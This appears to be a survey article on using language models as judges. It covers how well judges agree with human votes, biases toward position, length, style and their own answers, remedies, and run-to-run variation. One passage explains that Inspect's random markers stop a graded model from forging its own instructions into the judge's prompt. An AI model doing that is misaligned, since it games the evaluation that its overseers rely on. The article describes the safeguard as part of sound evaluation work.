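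The hypothesis about sample size held for every judge except Luna, but it concerns only the typical pair. Opus did not reach a stable match with the voters on about a third of the pairs, and grading more contests may not help. If voters prefer A in 60% of contests and a judge prefers B in 55%, grading a thousand more will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Han and Kim connect this to theoretical work by Dorner and colleagues on how a judge's bias limits the value of its labels.

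### Disagreements that judges share

All three low-cost judges picked a winner in 2,351 of the contests. All three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This supports the remaining hypothesis, but each contest had only one vote, so unusual votes could explain the overlap just as well as a shared bias could.

The results for whole pairs of systems suggest that unusual votes explain a good part of the overlap. Each pair has about 120 votes on average, so unusual votes largely cancel out. At this level, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23.

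Han and Kim also combined the five judges by majority vote. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.778 with the voters' ranking, meaning that it ordered four pairs differently, and 20 of its 21 significant conclusions matched the voters'. The majority vote did better than Opus, Sonnet or Luna alone and worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite. Three of the five judges were Claude models, so they could outvote the other two. A panel with a different mix might do better or worse.

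### Why earlier studies sound more optimistic

People often read two earlier studies as showing that judges can grade single answers poorly and still rank systems well. The hypothesis about rankings came from this reading.

Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges on answers from 63 systems to 500 difficult prompts. Forty judges paired one of ten language models with one of four grading formats. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to score the quality of an answer. They compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one from Chatbot Arena votes, and the highest rank correlation (tau) was 0.83.

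*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges on 18 systems and two sets of prompts. The Spearman correlation between a judge's ranking of the systems and the Arena ranking ranged from −0.13 for Llama 2 7B on one set to 0.94 for GPT-4o on the other.

In both studies, the Arena votes were on different conversations from the ones the judges graded, so neither study could measure how often judges and voters agreed on the same answers. Gera and colleagues argue from theory that a judge that is mediocre at grading single answers can still rank systems accurately. Their data show only that the judges with the best scores on RewardBench, a separate test of single comparisons, were not always the best at ranking systems.

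Gao and colleagues have more direct evidence from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, which has human judgments on individual answers. They ordered the judges by accuracy on single comparisons and then by how well each judge ranked the systems, and the two orders differed substantially. In the study of Arena contests, by contrast, the judges with higher kappas never had lower taus, but five judges are too few to establish whether the two measures generally agree.

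The results are also more similar than they seem, since all three studies found some judges that ranked systems much as people do and others that did not. With the Bradley–Terry method that Han and Kim used, the median tau of the 48 judges in *JuStRank* was 0.73, and only eight exceeded 0.8. As a group, the 48 would have failed the same test. Gao and colleagues' two best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, had taus between 0.75 and 0.84 in pairwise grading.

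Still, no judge in *JuStRank* did as badly as Luna. The lowest tau there was 0.36, for Mistral Large when it scored each answer by the probability it gave to "yes" after the question "Is this a good response?". When it chose a label from "Very Bad" to "Very Good" instead, its tau was 0.81. A poor ranking can therefore come from the grading format rather than the model. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim can't tell whether that caused its poor result. Haiku also ran without reasoning and matched the voters well, so that setting alone doesn't explain Luna's result.

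#### The number of systems and the gaps between them

Gera and colleagues had human rankings for 59 systems, or 1,711 pairs, so their tau values are much more precise than those computed from nine systems.

Judges are also less accurate at ordering systems that are close in quality. When Gao and colleagues counted only pairs within about 40 Arena rating points of each other, the tau of one GPT-4o setup fell by 25 points on a 100-point scale. A 40-point lead means the stronger system should win about 56% of contests.

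*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each system with a reference model. The version that corrects for answer length had a tau of 0.87 with the Arena ranking over all pairs of systems, but only 0.20 over pairs whose benchmark scores were within two points. Ignoring ties, that means it ordered about 93% of all pairs as people did, but only 60% of the close ones. Xu and colleagues estimate that recent papers typically report improvements of about two points, so the lower figure is more relevant to those papers.

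Han and Kim picked systems with many votes in mid-2025, and most were leading models at the time. These systems were probably closer in quality than the 63 in *JuStRank*, which would make them harder to rank. Human voters showed no significant preference in ten of the 33 pairs.

#### Where the human ranking comes from

The nine-system ranking is based on 4,000 human votes, compared with about 300,000 for the human ranking in *JuStRank*, so some of the six pairs that Opus and Sonnet ordered differently may reflect noise in the votes. In *JuStRank*, however, people voted on different prompts and answers from those the judges graded. Gera and colleagues assume that the two sets of prompts are similar enough to compare.

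A judge's tau could also change with the choice of human votes, even if its verdicts stayed the same. Users can continue a conversation after voting, and the next two chatbots then see the winning answer from the previous round. LMArena found that counting these later votes lowers the scores of all Gemini models and raises that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Han and Kim used only first votes, so their human ranking probably places Gemini models higher than one based on every vote would.

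### Choosing a judge from human votes

Haiku and Flash-Lite are cheaper than Opus and Sonnet but matched voters better. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they didn't test this. Their result is a reason to prefer Flash-Lite to Opus for predicting which chatbot users will like, but not for checking medical advice, where a popular answer can be wrong.

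The test of repeated conclusions also covered only low-cost judges, one from each provider. Two larger models from different providers might be more useful as checks on each other, or they might make more of the same mistakes.

Researchers disagree about what a comparison with people should measure. Brocai and Becker recommend comparing rankings, because agreement on single items gives too much weight to close pairs. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), which discusses judges that label search results, warns that a high rank correlation can hide bad labels and recommends checking the labels directly. Comparing rankings is the better test for choosing between systems, but checking labels is better when someone will act on individual verdicts, as a developer looking for failed answers would.

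Checking individual verdicts first is also more practical for a small project, which may have hundreds of answers but only three or four systems to rank. With 150 human votes, the margin of error on a judge's agreement rate is about eight points either way. By the rough calculation above, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite matched voters about 70% of the time, Haiku about 69% and Luna about 54%. So 150 votes would usually be enough to rule out Luna, but not to separate Flash-Lite from Haiku. The votes should come from the task that the judge will grade, as Bavaresco (2025) recommends, because a judge that agrees with Arena users about chatbot answers may not agree with doctors about diagnoses.

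## Tests for bias towards position, length, style and related models

Comparing a judge with human votes shows how often the two disagree, but not why. Researchers use bias tests to look for particular causes, changing one feature that shouldn't affect the grade, such as the order of two answers, while keeping everything else the same, and counting how many verdicts change.

### Changing one feature at a time

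*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested whether a document's apparent author affects its marks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon marked the same human-written documents many times. Only the filename changed, presenting the author as either a person or a language model, so the quality of the text can't explain the difference in marks. The language-model label tended to lower marks, but Claude on average gave documents with that label higher marks. The test's 10,944 gradings cost about $36, so researchers can afford to run a similar test whenever they change judges.

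Most features are harder to change without changing something else. Turning a paragraph into a list may also make it clearer or drop a detail, and then a changed verdict could be correct. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used automated edits to test for 12 biases. This is fast, but someone still has to check that each edit changed only what it should.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for formatting bias using pairs with one right and one wrong answer. It adds equations, step headings and labels to the wrong answer and leaves the right one as plain text. A judge that picks the wrong answer has made a mistake, whether or not readers like the formatting. To show that the formatting caused the mistake, one also needs to know how often the judge picks the wrong answer without the added formatting.

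Researchers report the results in two main ways. A flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the feature changes. A signed bias score also gives the direction:

$$b = P(\text{picks the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{picks the other answer})$$

If a judge compares 50 pairs of answers and picks the longer answer in 25, the shorter in 10 and neither in 15, its length bias is (25 − 10) / 50 = 0.30. A flip rate includes verdicts that would have changed if the researcher had just asked the judge again. These random changes mostly cancel out in a signed score like this one, so it better measures which candidates a new judge will help.

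### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Suppose a new system and a baseline are equally good, and a judge decides 85 of 100 comparisons on content and gives the other 15 to whichever answer comes first. If the baseline's answer always comes first, the baseline will win 57.5 comparisons on average and the new system 42.5.

Two recent measurements of position bias seem to contradict each other. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judges in 2025 on 50 pairs of identical answers. No judge's bias towards either position was above 0.04, and Soumik calls position bias negligible. But when Yang and colleagues, in their study of judge upgrades, reversed the order of the answers in LLMBar's misleading pairs, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts and the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%.

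This is probably because a competent judge can see when two answers are identical and call a tie. A test with identical answers therefore leaves out close decisions, where position might change the verdict, but Soumik's other results include them. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro called 12 ties when it saw each pair once. When a pair counted as a tie unless the judge picked the same answer in both orders, the number rose to 54, so at least 42 verdicts depended on the order or on chance. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives at least 69 of 391 verdicts, or 18%.

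Soumik calls this position sensitivity rather than position bias because the reversals may favour the first answer about as often as the second, which would add noise without helping either system. If the reversals mostly favour one position, they help whichever system's answers the pipeline puts there.

Position can matter for one criterion and hardly at all for another. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), DeepSeek V3.1 reversed its preference in 24.3% of comparisons on informativeness, but in only 0.2% on coherence, when the order of the two summaries was swapped. The judge reflected before giving its verdict and could call two summaries equal. It often did so on coherence because most of the summaries were fluent and coherent, and these ties left no preference to reverse. Without the reflection step, the figures were 18.6% for informativeness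 and 10.9% for coherence. A pipeline that forbids ties may therefore make the same judge look much more sensitive to order.

### Length and style

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. It is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. Soumik used two sets of answer pairs to separate length from content. In the first, a language model expanded short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. In the second, Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was better.

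All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the second set, so they could all recognize missing content. They differed on the padded answers:

| Judge | Length bias, plain prompt | Length bias, step-by-step reasoning | Style bias, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
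| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a length score can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers short answers, but the gap between Claude and Llama is too large to be chance. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for padding, and Claude's score changed sign. A published length bias is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge will behave with a different prompt.

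Yang and colleagues tested length more crudely by adding the same harmless filler text to answers. They measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Across eight judges, those with higher accuracy on LLMBar also changed fewer verdicts when the order of the answers changed, with a correlation of −0.957. All eight came from two model families, and the test used one dataset. Still, replacing a very small judge with a strong one should reduce the advantage of long-winded candidates.

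The style bias in the table is a preference for markdown, the symbols that chat software displays as headings, bullet points and bold text. The judges compared markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content, shown in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred markdown far more often than prose.

Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of these pairs themselves. On average they preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators, one of them the study's author, are too few to settle how much of the judges' preference is justified. Style bias also varied widely by topic. Claude's was +1.00 on maths questions, meaning it picked markdown every time, and 0.00 on creative writing. Two judges could therefore agree closely on a benchmark of stories but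 disagree about the same systems on a benchmark of technical questions.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, starts from judges' disagreements with people instead of a ready-made list of biases. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers used 1,830 cases of unanimous mismatch between human assessments and model judgments to find features that mislead judges. They then rewrote answers to have each feature and counted how often the verdict reversed:

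| Feature added to the answer | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites and in 36.6% of separate tests that changed an answer's length. Soumik found it the least biased of the five judges on both features. The results are compatible, because a "comprehensive list" can make an answer seem more thorough as well as change its layout, and a reversal rate counts changes in both directions. But a researcher who read only Soumik's table might mistakenly choose GPT-4o as a judge that ignores presentation.

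### When a bias changes the ranking

A bias affects a comparison between candidates only if the candidates differ in the relevant feature. If two systems write equally long answers, a judge's preference for length helps neither. When the candidates do differ, whether results from the old and new judges are comparable depends on whether both judges have the same bias.

Suppose system A answers in markdown and system B in plain prose, and B's answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons. A judge that ignores formatting gives B 60 wins. A judge strongly biased towards markdown wrongly gives A 30% of those wins, so B gets 42 and A gets 58. If another judge with the same bias replaces this one, the old and new scores are comparable, though both are wrong, but if the neutral judge replaces it, the ranking reverses.

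Four of Soumik's five judges had a style bias of 0.40 or more, so a researcher who used Claude Sonnet 4 to check a result from Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably confirm any advantage that came from markdown. With the plain prompt, these two judges had length biases of opposite sign, so the same check would be more likely to expose a padded answer.

The size of a bias also doesn't directly predict how much it will change benchmark scores. Soumik's pairs have identical content, so a judge can only choose between them by formatting. In ordinary comparisons, a large difference in quality will usually outweigh formatting, so style and length biases matter most when systems are nearly equal.

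### Why a high self-win rate proves little

Some biases depend on which model wrote the answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards answers from related models. Either bias can make a judge unusable for comparisons that include those models, even if it grades other models fairly.

The obvious test is to count how often a judge picks its own answer, but a strong model should often win. If a judge picks its own answer in 80% of comparisons with a weaker model, and its answers are in fact better in 80%, there is nothing to explain. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality, and they have used several:

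- **Human votes** show how often people prefer the same answers.
- **Verifiable answers**, such as maths results or code that a program can test, show which answer is right.
- **Outside judges** score the answers when there is no single right one.
- **Equal-quality pairs** leave out comparisons in which one answer is clearly better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula for what remains once quality is known. Let $a$ be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, $m$ the probability that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and $u$ the probability that it votes for its own answer when the other is better. Then

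$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m)$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.7, $m$ is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.5. The judge then picks its own answer in 78% of comparisons, 8 points more than the 70% in which its answer is better. Those 8 points are the difference between the 15% of comparisons in which it wrongly picks its own answer and the 7% in which it wrongly rejects it. A judge could have a net bias of zero and still pick its own answer in half of the comparisons where that answer is worse, if it rejected enough of its better answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on $u$.

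### Recognition or shared mistakes

Researchers agree that some judges favour their own answers more than they should, but disagree about the cause. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that self-recognition is part of the cause. They found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people better than chance. They then trained models to be better or worse at this, and found that a model's preference for its own text rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognize that text.

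Other explanations don't require a judge to recognize anything. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that models favour familiar text, meaning text whose words they would have predicted with high probability. A model's own text is familiar in this sense, but so is another model's text if it is written in a similar way.

Discussion of the Panickssery study under the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* raises a third possibility. A judge may grade an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the two answers. If the candidate is a copy of the same model, the answers are more likely to match, as they would be if one person answered twice, and the judge is more likely to mark the candidate correct.

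Questions with verifiable answers make it possible to check whether a judge's preference for its own answers is deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, programming and multiple-choice questions in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* They found that strong models' preference for their own answers was largely legitimate, because those answers were more often right. But when a strong model was wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. These cases are rarer because strong models make fewer mistakes, but they are where a reliable grader would be most useful.

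Roytburg and colleagues accept this distinction and ask whether harmful self-preference has anything to do with authorship. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, it is simply bad at grading the question. They applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 pairs of answers, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded what the control produced.

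The remainder varied widely across models and tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 62.0%, about 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B the difference was 23 points. These figures come from only 50 and 58 questions respectively. At the other extreme, GPT-4 was about 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which of these summaries were inferior, so the figure depends on one model's judgement.

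Their result weakens the claim that judges recognize and reward their own answers, but it doesn't show that a model can safely grade itself. Suppose models J and K each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and J grades both. J passes every correct answer. It rejects 90% of wrong answers to questions it can solve, but only half of wrong answers to questions it can't. All 30 of J's wrong answers are to questions it can't solve, so 15 pass. If half of K's wrong answers are to questions J can solve, only nine pass. J scores 85 and K scores 79, although they are equally accurate.

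In this example, J gives its own answers no special treatment. The control compares only answers to questions that both models got wrong, so it would correctly show no self-preference. But the leaderboard would still be off by six points in J's favour. That error matters to someone choosing a judge, whether it comes from self-recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes.

### Twenty models on answers of equal quality

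*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended questions, which have no answer key. Twenty models each answered 100 of them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

Each model then judged its own answer against other models' equally good answers, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it picked its own answer both times. The baseline was how often it picked an arbitrarily chosen target in pairs written entirely by other models. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the self-preference score:

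| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target in other models' pairs | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. Acting as the judge can therefore lower a candidate's score as well as raise it. On these figures, a contest between LongCat and Claude could have a different winner depending on which of them judges it.

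A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never picked the same answer in both orders, whoever wrote it, so its verdicts depended mostly on position and could show little self-preference. The study checks for this by having judges compare answers of very different quality, and it recommends only judges that pick the better answer at least 80% of the time.

The definition of "equal quality" is open to question. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, about twice the gap the researchers allowed between answers they called equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers chosen as hard cases, and their groupings matched the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. Random errors in the labels would mostly cancel out, but if GPT-5 and Gemini both undervalued LongCat's answers, for instance, LongCat's preference for its own answers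 would be justified.

Subtracting the baseline can't completely remove a judge's general tastes, such as a liking for lists, though Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does. In pairs written by other models, either answer can be the target, so a taste for lists helps the target about as often as it hurts. In pairs that include the judge's own answer, that answer is always the target. A judge that writes lists and likes them will therefore appear to favour itself, even if it likes other models' lists just as much. Removing formatting from all answers before grading would reduce this kind of preference but wouldn't affect one based on self-recognition.

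### Self-preference measured against human votes

Arena, formerly LMArena, compared judges with its users in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026), the analysis of twelve judges and 1,460 contests that Han and Kim cite. It reports that judges "prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do". This is a relative increase, so if users picked a model's responses in 40% of contests, the model itself would pick them in 68%.

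Human votes control for quality as users see it, so this is good evidence that a judge ranks itself higher than people do. It is weaker evidence about the cause. If all twelve judges favor thorough answers more than users do, a model that writes thorough answers will pick its own more often than users do, but the other eleven judges will also pick that model's answers more often. Comparing a judge's votes for its own responses with other judges' votes for those same responses isolates self-preference.

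Arena's ratio and Roytburg and colleagues' 10.4% could both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Arena measures how much more often a judge votes for itself than people vote for it, while Roytburg and colleagues measure how much more often it votes for its own bad answers than for other bad answers. A judge that misses the same errors in its own answers and in others' could do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

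### Related models and preference leakage

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both their own answers and those of related models too highly. Their statistical model of the scores used third-party ratings to account for answer quality. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) asked models that had been trained to have different characters to grade the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

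Some judges are biased against related models. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared three judges that write one word after another with three diffusion models, which refine many words of a passage at once. Two of the six gave answers from models of their own type lower scores than the other judges' verdicts would predict. In Han and Kim's results, Claude Opus favoured its own provider's systems, while Claude Haiku was biased against them. A shared provider is a reason to test for bias, but a researcher can't predict from it which way the bias will go.

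Models from different companies can also be related through their training. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model later judges the new one, it may favour answers that resemble its own, which researchers call preference leakage. This could have affected GPT-4's grading of the chatbot Vicuna in 2023, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, another OpenAI product.

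A model can also pick up a judge's preferences without training on answers the judge wrote. Developers use judges to select or score training data, and a model trained on those scores learns to produce what the judge rewards. *Auditing the Judge* warns that models can learn to write longer, more formal and heavily structured answers this way, according to EconoTimes. A candidate could then score well with that judge and less well with a judge that has different preferences.

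A rule against using a judge from the candidate's own provider doesn't catch either problem, and developers often don't disclose which other models they used in training. One controlled test is to train two copies of the same base model, one on answers from judge X and the other on answers from judge Y, and have both judges compare them. If each judge prefers the copy trained on its own answers, leakage is the likely cause, since the copies are otherwise alike. Researchers who can't train models can look for a candidate that ranks much higher with one judge than with judges from other providers. This is only a warning sign, because that judge may be the accurate one.

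### Which remedies work

#### Swapping the order

Grading each pair in both orders removes any advantage that one system gets from its position. It doubles the cost, and its effect on accuracy depends on how the pipeline treats disagreements between the two orders. Soumik counted them as ties and measured agreement with the reference labels:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
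|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |

Swapping is still a sound default for comparing systems by win rate, with ties worth half a win. Soumik advises against it on data like LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, but much of the drop there comes from the scoring rule. Every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every tie counts as an error, whereas 24% of the MT-Bench labels are ties. If a tie earned half a point on LLMBar, the score would be the judge's average accuracy over the two orders, except where the judge itself called a tie.

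#### Controlling for length and style

A researcher can measure the effect of length and subtract it. One way is to add the difference in length to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \log s_i - \log s_j + \gamma\,(\ell_i - \ell_j)$$

Here $s$ is a system's strength, as before, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $\gamma$ is how much the judge rewards extra length. Estimating $\gamma$ together with the strengths lets the researcher rank the systems as if their answers were equally long. The researcher should estimate $\gamma$ separately for each judge, because a correction taken from a judge that favors long answers would unfairly penalize long answers when applied to a neutral judge.

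Human rankings can need the same correction. When LMArena controlled for length and markdown in *Does Style Matter?* (2024), its ranking from users' votes changed. But if a system writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, the correction will remove some of its real advantage, so the ranking is worth reporting both with and without it.

Statistical corrections also leave some bias. EconoTimes reports that the adjustment in *Auditing the Judge* corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias. To reduce style bias, Soumik recommends formatting all answers the same way before the judge sees them. This suits ordinary prose, but changing the layout of code or tables may remove some of their meaning.

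#### Changing the grading prompt

Asking the judge to reason first reduced style bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The same instruction increased GPT-4o's length bias, as the earlier table shows. None of the nine grading strategies in Soumik's study, including the plain prompt, consistently reduced length bias.

Soumik's strongest strategy on MT-Bench combined reasoning with a five-part rubric and judged each pair of answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but barely changed agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. On LLMBar it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. A remedy chosen for the default judge may therefore be useless or harmful for its replacement, so researchers should test it again after changing judges.

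Changing the prompt does not reliably reduce self-preference either. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having judges reason before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their stricter control, and the Qwen models tended to favour themselves more after reasoning. Yang, Hu and colleagues instead had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% among the models with a strong bias.

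#### Excluding related judges

The safest way to avoid self-preference is not to let a model grade its own answers. This works whether the cause is recognition, familiar wording or shared mistakes. It is also reasonable to exclude other models from the candidate's provider and any model known to have helped train the candidate, although the evidence for family preference is weaker.

Excluding related judges is easy when a researcher compares two systems and can find a capable judge unrelated to both. It is harder on a leaderboard that includes every major provider, because any strong judge is related to some of the candidates. If each candidate had a different unrelated judge, one could gain several points just by getting a lenient judge. Better options are to use the same judge for every candidate and mark the scores of related models as unreliable, or to have several judges grade every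 candidate and leave out each judge's verdicts on models related to it. The second option needs a correction for differences in strictness, because the candidates' averages no longer come from the same set of judges.

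## Whether the same judge gives the same result again

Scores can change even if nobody replaces the judge. The same model may give a different verdict on the same prompt a minute later, and repeated runs deal with this variation. A year later, the provider may have put another model behind the same name or switched the old one off, and regrading stored answers deals with this change. Another team may also be unable to rebuild the evaluation because the original report left out the prompt or a setting, and only a full record prevents this.

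### Temperature and seeds

The temperature, $T$, reshapes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the software draws one at random. If $P(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ at a temperature of 1, it becomes

$$P_T(i) = \frac{P(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j P(j)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.7 to the verdict "A" and 0.3 to "B". It will answer "B" in 30% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 16% at 0.5. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "A". If the judge reasons before its verdict, the software chooses each token of the reasoning in the same way, so two runs can reach the verdict through different arguments.

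A seed is the starting number for the random draws. Reusing a seed repeats the draws, but as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, this controls only the randomness of sampling. It doesn't remove numerical differences that arise while the server calculates the probabilities.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

A language model that doesn't choose its words at random should give identical replies to identical prompts. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM-as-a-judge among the methods that rely on this assumption, which is often false. The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

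In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why the order of additions changes from one request to the next. A server batches requests from many users, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch's size. The same grading prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the reply, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is more likely, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different token.

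The lab asked a large open-weight Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the lab made the calculations batch-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

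This fix slows the model down. In the lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes work to bring the method to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead in SGLang at about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Researchers who run their own judge with vLLM, another serving program, can switch on a batch-invariant mode. According to vLLM's *batch invariance*, this mode works on several kinds of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. Researchers who use a hosted judge can't control how the provider groups their requests.

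### Repeating a grade in Inspect

UK AISI warns that Inspect runs the judge with the provider's default settings. These often include a temperature of 1 and no seed, so borderline grades can change from run to run. The standard grading functions have no temperature setting of their own, so the researcher has to attach the settings to the judge:

`get_model("openai/gpt-6-luna", config=GenerateConfig(reasoning_effort="none", temperature=0))`

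The example switches reasoning off so that Inspect doesn't drop the temperature setting. A judge may grade worse without reasoning, so this could make the grades more consistent but less accurate. According to UK AISI, Anthropic's models always reject a temperature setting, and the interface that Inspect uses by default for GPT-5 and later OpenAI models doesn't accept a seed. For many current judges, the practical option is to run the grading several times and measure the variation.

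Even a deterministic judge may give different grades when Inspect regrades a saved log, because the default grading prompt is different each time. Inspect puts markers around the question, the criterion and the candidate's answer, and each marker includes a random eight-character code that changes with every request. The candidate writes its answer before the code exists, so it can't forge a marker to pass its own instructions off as part of the grading prompt. A custom template without the code allows the same prompt to be repeated exactly, but removes this protection. If the log contains the raw request, a researcher can instead resend that exact prompt.

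### How often verdicts change

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that judge's majority verdict on the pair. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because both judges were consistent on most pairs and nearly random on a few. At temperature 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

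Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so a typical benchmark should show less variation. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs in the main experiment, so some of the changes may come from position rather than sampling.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict gives a steadier result. If a judge picks A in 70% of runs, a single run will return B 30% of the time. The majority verdict will be B 16% of the time with five runs and 8% with 11. On average, Yagubyan's judges needed 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95% probability. That takes 11 times as many judge calls as a single run, so it makes most sense when someone will act on individual verdicts. In an average over hundreds of items, random changes largely cancel out.

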